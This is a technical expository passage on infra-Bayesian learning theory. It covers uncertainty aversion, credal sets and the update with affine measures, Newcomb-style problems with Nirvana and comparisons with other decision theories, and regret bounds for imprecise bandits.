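In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed which preferences lead to maximin. Their key axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two gambles like a hedge between them at least as much. For example, she might be indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. If a fair coin decides which bet counts, she has an even chance of winning whatever the proportions are. Another axiom requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still does after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure payoff.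 Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any third gamble. Together with some routine conditions, such as a consistent ranking of all options, the axioms imply that she chooses as if she had a closed convex set of distributions and maximised her lowest expected utility over it.

These theories describe how to believe and choose, but not how an agent could learn which incomplete hypotheses are true. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) addresses this question for prediction. Its forecaster starts with a countable list of incomplete hypotheses, which can be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. Kosoy proved that, with probability 1, the forecasts converge to every hypothesis on the list that the environment satisfies. The rest of the environment can be arbitrary, and an opponent may even choose it after seeing the forecasts.

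The proof uses an imaginary market in which gamblers bet against the forecaster. Suppose one hypothesis is that each bit in an even position repeats in the next position. If the forecaster gives the repetition a probability of only 0.6, a gambler can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the bit repeats. If the hypothesis is true, this gambler wins every time. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers together never make a net profit, which limits how much any one of them can win. The probability of a repetition therefore has to approach 1, because otherwise the gambler's winnings would grow without limit.

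Kosoy notes that earlier methods could already handle this example if only the next bit mattered. Her theorem also covers forecasts further ahead and hypotheses about particular properties of an observation. One such hypothesis gives each of three possible readings a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. It holds for any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. The theorem is of limited use to an agent because it establishes that suitable forecasts exist but gives no efficient way to compute them, and because it covers predictions but not actions.

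The 2020 sequence by Diffractor and Vanessa extended the approach to agents that act, using maximin to choose policies. According to adamShimi, they learned of Walley's work only after finishing most of their own. In a 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already considered an equivalent way of updating such beliefs, in a different mathematical form. She listed the link to reinforcement learning, including bounds on regret, among the new contributions.

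Credal sets now also appear in mainstream learning theory, where the data a program is used on often differ from its training data. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets and derives error bounds with and without assuming realizability. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (Cuzzolin, 2024) studies what realizability should mean when the training and test data come from distributions in the same credal set.

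### Would a good prior do as well?

A Bayesian can object that credal sets are unnecessary because she could instead choose a sensible prior over the part of the world she doesn't understand. Filan raised a version of this objection when he asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the credal set.

In the betting example, a Bayesian may lose nothing. Suppose all her hypotheses treat the odd bits as independent tosses of a fair coin and differ only about the even bits. Each odd bit then halves the probability of every hypothesis, so the probabilities are unchanged after rescaling. She still learns the even-day rule, even if the odd bits are nothing like tosses of a fair coin. On odd days she thinks betting and abstaining are equally good, so she can abstain and earn 0.65 like the maximin agent.

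This agreement depends on how much abstaining pays. If it paid 0.49, she would bet on every odd day, since she expects a bet to earn 0.5. Anyone who could foresee her bets and set the odd-day bits could make her lose all of them, and she would earn only 0.4 a day. A maximin agent without a secret coin would abstain on those days and get 0.645. Kosoy replied to Filan that averaging generally brings back the old form of realizability, while a maximin agent's guarantee covers every environment in the credal set.

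Kosoy also argued that false assumptions about the odd bits can stop a Bayesian from learning about the even bits. The fair-coin prior shows that this does not always happen, but it can happen when each hypothesis combines a claim about the even bits with a claim about the odd bits. Suppose the first hypothesis says that the even bits are 1 with probability 0.8 and the odd bits are fair, while the second says that the even bits are fair and the odd bits are 1 with probability 0.1. The even bits are actually 1 with probability 0.8, and the odd bits are all 0. Each odd day multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 1.8, while a typical even day divides them by about 1.2. The agent becomes certain that the even bits are fair, although the first hypothesis was exactly right about them.

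The best candidate for a good prior is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses. It gives weight to every pattern a program can produce. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, tested it on sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are arbitrary. They remark that any child would quickly learn to predict the even bits. Solomonoff induction in its basic form can fail to learn this. Its probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the method eventually predicts the even bits, as well as the bits fixed by any other computable rule.

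This is good evidence for the objection, since a single prior learns partial regularities without a correct model of the rest. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) point out that the 2011 proof relies on a result for which they could find no public proof. They prove by another route that the errors shrink to zero and that the sum of the squared errors is finite. But learning may be slow, because their bound on this sum roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the program for the pattern, and they do not know whether a much better bound is possible. For rules that classify inputs and run within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only a little faster than the cube of the program's length.

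*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gets much better bounds by using a more powerful predictor. This predictor has access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the device. An incomplete hypothesis here is a computable rule that gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of the next bit. The proof compares the predictor with a copy that makes the same forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the limits to the nearest limit. The copy is one of the predictor's own hypotheses, so it can outperform the predictor only by a bounded amount. If the true probabilities stay within the limits, the predictor's forecasts must therefore approach the permitted range. For a rule that takes 100 bits to write down, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more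 than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, plus a constant that is the same for every rule.

However, no agent can run either predictor, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable and no program can fully implement a reflective oracle. An agent has to use a prior it can compute, and an environment at least as powerful as the agent can compute the same forecasts and act against them. The counterexample to the basic form of Solomonoff induction likewise uses the method's own predictions to choose the odd-numbered bits.

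These results are also about prediction, and predicting the even bits accurately does not protect an agent from bad bets on odd days. Both predictors still give each odd bit a definite probability, which may be badly wrong, and an agent that maximises expected reward will act on that probability. For a prior to replace the credal set in general, the agent would have to be able to compute the prior, and the prior would have to be right about the part of the world that the agent cannot model.

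Exp3 is another alternative to credal sets. If one of its experts bets on 1 on even days and abstains on odd days, Exp3 will also come close to 0.65 a day or better, because a bet has no effect on later days. Credal sets are more useful when actions have lasting consequences, as when the fisherman depletes the lake by fishing heavily. A hypothesis can describe how the lake recovers without specifying the weather or the price of fish, and the agent can use it to plan months ahead.

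## How are incomplete hypotheses updated, and what if the world reacts to the agent's policy?

An agent that plans ahead also has to revise its beliefs as observations come in. For an agent with a credal set, the obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, but if the agent also uses maximin, this can make it abandon a good plan as soon as it learns something.

### News that reverses a plan

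The economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous an urn that holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Suppose the agent can choose one of two tickets, each of which pays 1 if it wins. The first ticket wins on black or yellow. There are always 60 such balls, so it guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3. The second ticket wins on red or yellow. If the urn has no yellow balls, only the 30 red ones win, so this ticket guarantees an expected payoff of only 1/3, and the agent takes the first.

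Someone now draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The first ticket can now win only on black, which has probability 0 if the urn has no black balls. The second ticket can win only on red, which in the worst case, an urn with 60 black balls, has probability 30/90, or 1/3. After conditioning every distribution, the agent values the first ticket at 0 and the second at 1/3, so it wants to swap.

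Both tickets win on yellow, so an agent that swaps whenever the ball is not yellow does as well as one that took the second ticket at the start. Its guarantee drops from 2/3 to 1/3. The agent would even pay a fee of 0.3 to swap, which lowers the guarantee of the whole plan to about 0.03. Decision theorists would say this agent is not dynamically consistent, because it does not still want to follow its original plan after every observation.

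The trouble arises because the urn with 60 yellow balls is the worst one for the first ticket once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow. But in this urn the ticket had a 2/3 chance of winning on yellow, and conditioning discards that part of its value. Conditioning also ignores how likely the observation was under each urn. The probability of "not yellow" is only 1/3 for an urn with 60 yellow balls and 1 for an urn with none, yet Murphy may pick either urn afterwards.

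### Keeping the value of the excluded branch

Diffractor and Vanessa solve this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The result is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, where neither number is negative. If f is the agent's reward for each possible history, the affine measure gives it the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The scale records how much probability is left, and the offset records the reward the agent would have expected in branches that its observations have ruled out. An infradistribution is a set of affine measures, and the value of f is the lowest value that any member gives it. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. An infradistribution also includes every affine measure that could be added without changing any of these lowest values, so two sets that always give the same values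 count as the same hypothesis.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple form of the update. For each affine measure, the agent removes the probability of all histories that contradict the observation. It then works out how much those histories contributed to its expected reward and adds that amount to the offset.

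In the urn, the news "not yellow" excludes the yellow branch, where both tickets would have paid 1. The probability of yellow therefore moves into the offset. For three of the possible urns, this gives:

| Black balls | Left on red | Left on black | Offset | First ticket | Second ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

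The lowest values are 2/3 for the first ticket and 1/3 for the second, just as before the draw, so the agent keeps the first ticket.

Finally, the agent rescales the values so that a guaranteed reward of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 is worth 1. It subtracts the value of getting 0 on the remaining branch, then divides by the difference between the values of getting 1 and getting 0 there. Here those two values are already 1 and 0, so nothing changes. In general, rescaling changes the numbers but not how the agent ranks its options.

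Bayes' rule is the special case with a single distribution. Suppose the agent knows that the urn holds 30 balls of each colour, so only the middle row applies. Getting 0 on the remaining branch is worth 1/3, because of the offset, and getting 1 is worth 1. The first ticket is worth 2/3. Subtracting 1/3 from the ticket's value and dividing by the difference between 1 and 1/3 gives 1/2, the probability of black that Bayes' rule gives after the news. The subtraction removes the offset because, with one distribution, the offset is the same for every option still open. With several distributions, the offsets differ and affect which distribution is the worst.

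An agent with several weighted hypotheses also has to revise the weights. It multiplies each weight by the difference, under that hypothesis, between the value of getting 1 on the observed branch and the value of getting 0 there. If the hypothesis is a single probability distribution, this difference is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. If nothing the agent does can matter any longer under a hypothesis, the difference is 0, and so is the hypothesis's new weight.

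### What consistency costs

The update depends on rewards the agent can no longer get. Suppose yellow loses on both tickets, so that the first wins only on black and the second only on red. Before the draw, the first guarantees 0 and the second 1/3, so the agent takes the second. After the news "not yellow", it faces the same choice as in the original example, between winning on black and winning on red, but it now prefers red instead of black.

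The payout on yellow still matters when the agent knows the ball isn't yellow, because an agent that ignored it would have to make the same choice in both cases, and in one of them it would break its plan. A Bayesian avoids the problem because the payout on yellow adds the same amount to both tickets, so it never affects which ticket she prefers.

The weights depend on these rewards too. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the urn has exactly 30 balls of each colour. If yellow wins, the amounts at stake after the news are 1 for the unknown mix and 2/3 for the rival, so the odds of the unknown mix rise by 50%. If yellow loses, the amounts are 1/3 and 2/3, so the same news halves the odds.

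The agent also has to know what it would have done in branches that didn't happen. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that landed up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says.

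Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent would have said "tails" after the coin landed tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "tails" then guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads" guarantees only 0.25, so "tails" is better. If the agent would have said "heads" after the coin landed tails, the offsets are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" still guarantees 0.25, but saying "tails" now guarantees 0, so "heads" is better. If each environment were conditioned separately, both words would have value 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

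An infra-Bayesian agent's updated beliefs depend on its goals, so two agents with the same evidence and the same initial hypotheses can end up with different beliefs. If an agent's goals change, it has to work out new offsets, whereas a Bayesian can update once and use the resulting beliefs for any bet. An agent could avoid updating altogether by choosing its whole policy at the start, but then it would have to plan for every possible history.

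### Worlds that react to policies

An agent's rewards often depend on what others expect it to do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. If other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, careful driving may look best, because it prevents accidents and adds little time. But if the car is always careful and everyone knows it, drivers will cut in front of it, and its journeys will take much longer. The lender in the earlier example also responds to a policy, by lending only to people likely to repay.

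These are policy-dependent environments. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study similar environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done in other circumstances. They propose measuring an agent's capacity for self-reflection by its average performance across many such environments.

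Infra-Bayesianism describes policy-dependent environments with laws, which map each policy to a credal set over the histories that may follow from it. For the borrower, the law maps "always repay" to histories in which he gets loans worth 4 each, and "always keep the money" to histories in which he gets no loans. A maximin agent that knows this law compares the worst cases of the two policies and repays.

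An ordinary environment, which responds only to actions, also defines a law, since each policy produces some distribution over histories in that environment. A set of environments defines a law too. The law is the more basic description because different sets can lead to the same law. Suppose one environment always shows the agent a 0 and another always shows it a 1. If the agent doesn't randomise, adding a third environment that shows 0 after one of the agent's two actions and 1 after the other leaves the law unchanged, because either number could already follow either action.

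### Newcomb's problem

The best-known policy-dependent environment is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing 1 and an opaque box. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put 10 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and nothing if it predicted two-boxing.

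| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

Let α be the probability that the prediction is correct. The expected rewards are then:

One-boxing: α × 10 + (1 − α) × 0 = 10α

Two-boxing: (1 − α) × 11 + α × 1 = 11 − 10α

One-boxing is better when 20α > 11, that is, when the predictor's accuracy α exceeds 0.55. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 2. In the usual version, the boxes hold $1,000 and $1,000,000, and one-boxing is better when the accuracy exceeds 0.5005.

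The problem is hard because there is also a good argument for taking both boxes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in either case taking both earns 1 more.

A law for this problem maps each policy to the rewards that follow from it, so the agent can compare 10α for one-boxing with 11 − 10α for two-boxing. The law can also be incomplete, for example if the agent knows only that the accuracy α is between 0.5 and 0.9. One-boxing then yields at least 5, and two-boxing yields at least 2. The agent one-boxes because its guaranteed reward is higher, and it doesn't need a probability for each possible accuracy.

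### Where ordinary learners end up

Bell and colleagues studied ordinary reinforcement learning in policy-dependent environments. They considered value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with that same probability.

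With the payoffs above, suppose the learner one-boxes 90% of the time. The box is then full 90% of the time, so one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 10. The learner therefore two-boxes more often, and the predictor fills the box less often. When the learner one-boxes half the time, the averages are 5 and 6, so two-boxing still looks better by 1. The only policy the learner can settle on is always two-boxing, which earns 1 per round, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

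Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. If a value-based learner's estimates become accurate and its policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning learn accurate estimates if they keep trying every action, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds smoothly to changes in policy. Such environments always have at least one ratifiable policy, but it need not be the best policy, as Newcomb's problem shows.

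The learner may also never converge. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death has chosen the same one. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. But a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot keep the probabilities equal, so it never converges.

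A learner that chooses more smoothly among actions can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated such a learner on a variant of the problem in which the best policy is to go to one city two thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy as long as the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of learner almost surely fails to converge.

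If the predictor predicts the agent's actual choice with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. When the accuracy is high, the agent can then learn to one-box by trying each option and comparing the results. In a small experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that unmodified learning algorithms reached the answer with the highest expected utility in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues also point out that scoring whole policies instead of single actions avoids the failure, though they were unsure how practical this would be.

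### Nirvana

A law can describe a predictor directly, but learning and planning methods are easier to design for environments that respond only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa found a way to describe a predictor with a set of such environments. For each policy the agent might have, the set includes an environment in which the predictor has already predicted that policy. If the agent then deviates from that policy, it goes to Nirvana, a state of infinite reward.

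Murphy wants the agent to do badly, so he avoids any environment that would send it to Nirvana. With a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, the rewards are:

| | Predictor has predicted one-boxing | Predictor has predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The agent one-boxes. Without Nirvana, the worst-case payoffs would be 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. If the predictor makes mistakes, each environment also includes the chance that the predictor fills the box wrongly after reading the policy. The agent goes to Nirvana only if it departs from the policy assigned to that environment, so the worst-case payoffs are again 10α for one-boxing and 11 − 10α for two-boxing.

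Nirvana's infinite reward marks a combination of policy and environment that cannot occur, so the agent doesn't expect to receive it. If a hypothesis allows no history for some policy, Murphy has nothing to choose from, and the minimum of an empty set is infinity by convention. A later comment on Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction reports that Nirvana first looked like a "weird hack" but follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, and interprets the missing probability as the chance of a logical contradiction. In that version the agent minimises its expected loss, and the missing probability adds no loss.

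An infinite reward causes problems when the agent can randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to one-box has a 50% chance of departing from either prediction. Its expected reward is infinite in both environments, so the coin toss looks better than anything else. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore consider only policies that don't randomise. They also describe a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward forever. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems.

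Nirvana also has trouble with predictions that the agent never gets a chance to prove wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and a perfect predictor puts 10 in the second box only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it full. An agent that would one-box then gets 10, and an agent that would two-box gets 1. But Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expected two-boxing and left the second box empty. An agent that would have one-boxed never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the prediction. If the agent takes both boxes when the second is empty, both policies have a worst case of 1, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing when the box is full.

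A small chance of error can solve this problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box wrongly 1% of the time, and Nirvana is worth 1,000. If Murphy picks the wrong prediction for an agent that would one-box on seeing a full box, the agent has a 1% chance of seeing one and reaching Nirvana. This adds 10 to the agent's expected reward, so Murphy picks the correct prediction instead. The agent's worst case is then 9.91, compared with 1.10 for two-boxing. If Nirvana were worth only 11, both policies would have a worst case of 1.10. An infinite reward would work with any chance of error above zero.

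Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers these versions of the problem for agents that face them repeatedly. It states a theorem relating the best policy in the translated problem to the best policy in the original, under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this condition requires that an agent whose policy differs from the prediction have a real chance of revealing the difference. A law can still describe the cases that fail this condition, but the agent then can't use the simpler form that makes learning and planning easier.

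### Other decision theories

An agent using causal decision theory chooses the action with the best causal consequences. Its choice cannot change what is in the boxes, so it takes both. An agent using evidential decision theory treats its action as evidence about the rest of the world. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that the box is full, so this agent leaves the other box if the predictor is accurate enough. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations, whatever it later observes.

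Evidential reasoning gives a worse result in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost the owner a million dollars. A blackmailer who knows whether the house has termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner would pay the thousand dollars the letter demands. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays, even though paying doesn't protect the house. An owner whose policy is to pay loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner whose policy is to refuse.

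In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. But causal and evidential agents refuse to pay once they learn the coin landed tails, because paying would then only lose them $100.

| | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Infra-Bayesian |
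|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (accurate predictor) | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |

The offset and Nirvana together make an infra-Bayesian agent pay in counterfactual mugging. After tails, the environment in which the predictor expected payment has an offset of $5,000, from the half chance of $10,000 on heads. The environment in which it expected refusal has an offset of $0. Paying is worth $4,950 in the first environment and leads to Nirvana in the second. Refusing leads to Nirvana in the first and is worth $0 in the second. The worst case is therefore $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. It behaves like an updateless agent even though it updates its beliefs.

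A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* asked why one shouldn't just combine Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. That would work equally well for the three problems above, because the agent knows all the relevant probabilities. The reply on that page named realizability as the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism. A Bayesian updateless agent still needs a prior that includes the true environment, including the predictor, whereas an incomplete law can bound the predictor's accuracy without describing how it works.

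Aryal and colleagues argue that their infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential agent, which they say misunderstands the causal structure. The agent's choice is weak evidence for the theory, because they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to compare the resulting rewards and didn't have to learn anything.

A defender of causal decision theory can also reject the standard by which these results count as successes. Agents with a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging do better on average, but an agent that has already seen tails gives up $100 and gets nothing back. If it will face many such tosses, its policy will earn it money on the others. If it faces only this toss, the case for paying depends on whether a rational agent should keep to a plan that was best before it knew how the coin landed.

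## How fast can an agent learn the regularities its world has?

An agent with incomplete hypotheses cannot expect to match the best policy for its true environment, because that policy may depend on details that none of its hypotheses describe. Its regret is therefore usually measured against a lower benchmark, the highest reward that a policy can guarantee given a true hypothesis.

### Regret against an incomplete hypothesis

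In the betting example, the best policy for an agent that knows only the even-day rule guarantees 0.65 a day, or 650 over 1,000 days. An agent that first has to discover the rule will do worse. If it earns 630 on average when Murphy does his worst, its regret is 20.

For a hypothesis H and T rounds, the definition is:

Regret = T × V_H − (the agent's lowest expected total reward in any environment that satisfies H)

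V_H is the highest average reward per round that a policy can guarantee under H. Murphy may change his behaviour over time and respond to everything the agent has done, as long as he obeys H.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than time under every hypothesis in the class. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an agent using such an algorithm also benefits when its environment is not hostile. For every hypothesis the environment satisfies, including the one with the highest guarantee, the agent earns at least the reward that the hypothesis guarantees, minus its regret.

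Suppose the agent's class also contains the narrow hypothesis that the odd bits are all 0, which guarantees 0.9 a day. If this hypothesis is true, the agent's average has to approach at least 0.9. Otherwise, the agent is guaranteed only 0.65.

Learning is fairly easy when there are only a few actions. Suppose one action guarantees a reward of 0.7 per round, and Murphy lets another give 1 for a while to attract the agent, then cuts its reward to 0. An agent that usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, and occasionally tries the others, loses little. It leaves the second action once that action's average drops below 0.7, so it has still received about 0.7 per round from it. Exp3 also works here, but its regret grows with the number of actions, so it doesn't help when there are infinitely many.

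### Imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies bandit problems, in which actions are called arms and there can be infinitely many of them. Each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm. The agent then sees an outcome drawn from this distribution, and the outcome may tell it more than its reward. The agent knows the class of hypotheses but not which one is true.

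In one of Kosoy's examples, a town must set its traffic lights. One road leads from the houses to the beach and another from the houses to the cinema. A third road crosses both, with a traffic light at each crossing. The average number of drivers on the third road is fixed but unknown, and so is the average total number of drivers going to the beach or the cinema. The split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, and the hypotheses don't specify it.

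Suppose each light repeats every 60 seconds, and there are 1,000 leisure drivers and 1,000 crossing drivers a day. If a light is red for r seconds, a driver arrives during red with probability r/60 and then waits r/2 seconds on average, so the average wait is r²/120. If both lights are red for leisure drivers for 40 seconds, they are red for crossing drivers for 20. A leisure driver then waits 13.3 seconds on average, and a crossing driver waits 3.3 seconds at each of two lights. The total is 20,000 seconds a day, however the leisure drivers divide between the two roads. No other timing guarantees a lower total, because making one light quicker for leisure drivers slows the crossing traffic, and in the worst case all the leisure drivers take the other road.

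If there are 2,000 leisure drivers instead, the best setting is 30 seconds, which loses a total of 30,000 seconds a day. Staying at 40 seconds would lose another 3,333. So the town has to learn the two averages but not predict who goes to the beach.

An ordinary bandit algorithm assumes that a given setting always leads to the same average waiting time. Adversarial algorithms for infinitely many arms drop this assumption, but they require each day's reward to vary in a regular way with the setting. This requirement could fail, because drivers might all change their plans when a light's setting passes some threshold. Kosoy's method requires only that the credal sets vary regularly with the setting.

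### The IUCB algorithm

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), represents hypotheses as points in a space with Z dimensions, where Z is roughly the number of unknown quantities. It starts with all of them and repeats the following cycle:

1. Among the remaining hypotheses, find the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and find the best arm under it.
2. Play that arm again and again, and keep track of the average outcome.
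3. After τ rounds, measure how far each remaining hypothesis is from the nearest point that fits the average outcome exactly. Stop playing the arm once the largest of these distances is at least 2(Z + 1)η/√τ, where η is a safety margin.
4. Rule out every hypothesis whose distance is more than η/√τ, and start a new cycle.

The cut-off η/√τ allows for chance, and it halves when the agent plays four times as many rounds. The margin η has to be large enough that the agent is unlikely to rule out the true hypothesis. By the time the agent stops, at least one hypothesis is at a distance of 2(Z + 1) times the cut-off, or six times in two dimensions. Each cycle therefore removes a substantial part of the remaining hypotheses, and Kosoy shows that further cycles hardly matter after at most about Z² cycles, up to logarithmic factors.

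The algorithm is optimistic because it acts on the remaining hypothesis that guarantees the highest reward. As long as the true hypothesis remains, this reward is at least as high as the one the true hypothesis guarantees. If the chosen arm earns about as much as the optimistic hypothesis guarantees, the agent has no regret. If it earns less, the average outcome doesn't fit that hypothesis, and the agent will soon rule it out. Murphy can prevent the agent from ruling out a false hypothesis by behaving as if it were true, but then the agent earns the reward that hypothesis guarantees.

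### What the speed depends on

Kosoy proves that the regret of IUCB over T rounds is at most about

R × Z² × W^(5/6) × √T / S

This leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term. W is the number of independent equations each hypothesis imposes (two in the traffic example). The number of arms does not matter, because the algorithm only plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is 10 times as high, so the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth.

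S measures how sharply a hypothesis cuts through the set of possible average outcomes. Suppose this set is a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis allows only the outcomes on one line. Moving the line by 0.005 barely changes the length of the allowed stretch if the line runs through the centre. But if the line is 0.995 from the centre, the allowed stretch is 0.2 long, and moving the line outwards by 0.005 reduces it to a single point. A small error in such a hypothesis can therefore lead to a large error in its guarantee.

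We define S exactly using the points that satisfy a hypothesis's equations but lie outside the set of possible outcomes. For each such point, we divide its distance from the nearest possible outcome by its distance from the nearest outcome the hypothesis allows. S is the greatest lower bound of this ratio over all such points, arms and hypotheses. It is 1 for the line through the centre and about 0.1 for the other line.

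R is high when differences between hypotheses are easy to see with some arms and almost invisible with others. In one of Kosoy's examples, each hypothesis has a best arm that guarantees a reward close to 0, while nearly every other arm guarantees only about −1. Those other arms also impose almost the same constraint under every hypothesis, so playing them reveals little about which arm is best, and the agent has to search for it.

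If R is about T^1.5 in this example, every algorithm has regret proportional to T, so any bound of this form has to depend on R. But it might depend on R less strongly than Kosoy's does, because the example only shows that the bound has to grow at least as fast as the cube root of R. A similar example with S shows that a bound proportional to √T has to grow at least about as fast as 1/√S, while Kosoy's grows as 1/S. Kosoy does not know whether the bound has to depend on W.

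Kosoy's example with S also shows why she requires hypotheses to be equations. Many natural incomplete hypotheses are inequalities, such as "at most 25 of the 100 balls are red". If S approaches zero, the hypotheses turn into inequalities, and every algorithm's regret grows at least as fast as T^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the space of arms. For D = 21, that is T^0.9, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round would fall by only about 37%.

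In some problems, learning is much faster. Suppose a false hypothesis has a guarantee at least as high as the true one but recommends a worse arm. If the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for this arm are always at least g apart, Murphy cannot obey the true hypothesis while imitating the false one. Kosoy proves that regret then grows only logarithmically in T, although the bound contains the factor Z⁴/g.

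The dependence on Z is the clearest weakness of the 2024 result. Ordinary linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, are a special case of Kosoy's setting. For these, her bound grows with Z², but Dani, Hayes and Kakade had already found an algorithm whose regret grows only with Z, and proved that no algorithm can do much better. With 100 features, Kosoy's bound is about 100 times as high, so guaranteeing the same average regret per round would take about 10,000 times as many rounds.

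### The decision-estimation coefficient

Appel and Kosoy removed this extra factor of Z by adapting the decision-estimation coefficient, a general measure of how hard a learning problem is. Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced the coefficient for ordinary complete hypotheses. It is based on the idea that a good choice of action should either earn a high reward or help the agent find out which hypothesis is true.

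Suppose M̄ is the agent's current estimate of how outcomes depend on actions, and it draws its next action from a distribution p. Some hypotheses M predict almost the same outcomes as M̄ for the actions that p makes likely, so the agent would learn little about them. The coefficient is the highest regret under any of these hypotheses, for the best choice of p:

min over p of max over M of (V_M − E_p[f_M(a)]), for all M with E_p[D²(M̄(a), M(a))] ≤ ε²

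Here f_M(a) is the expected reward of action a under M, and V_M is the highest such reward. D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, and D² is half the sum of (√p₁ − √p₂)² over all outcomes, where p₁ and p₂ are an outcome's probabilities under the two distributions. D² is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no possible outcome in common. For two coins with a 50% and a 60% chance of heads, D² is about 0.005.

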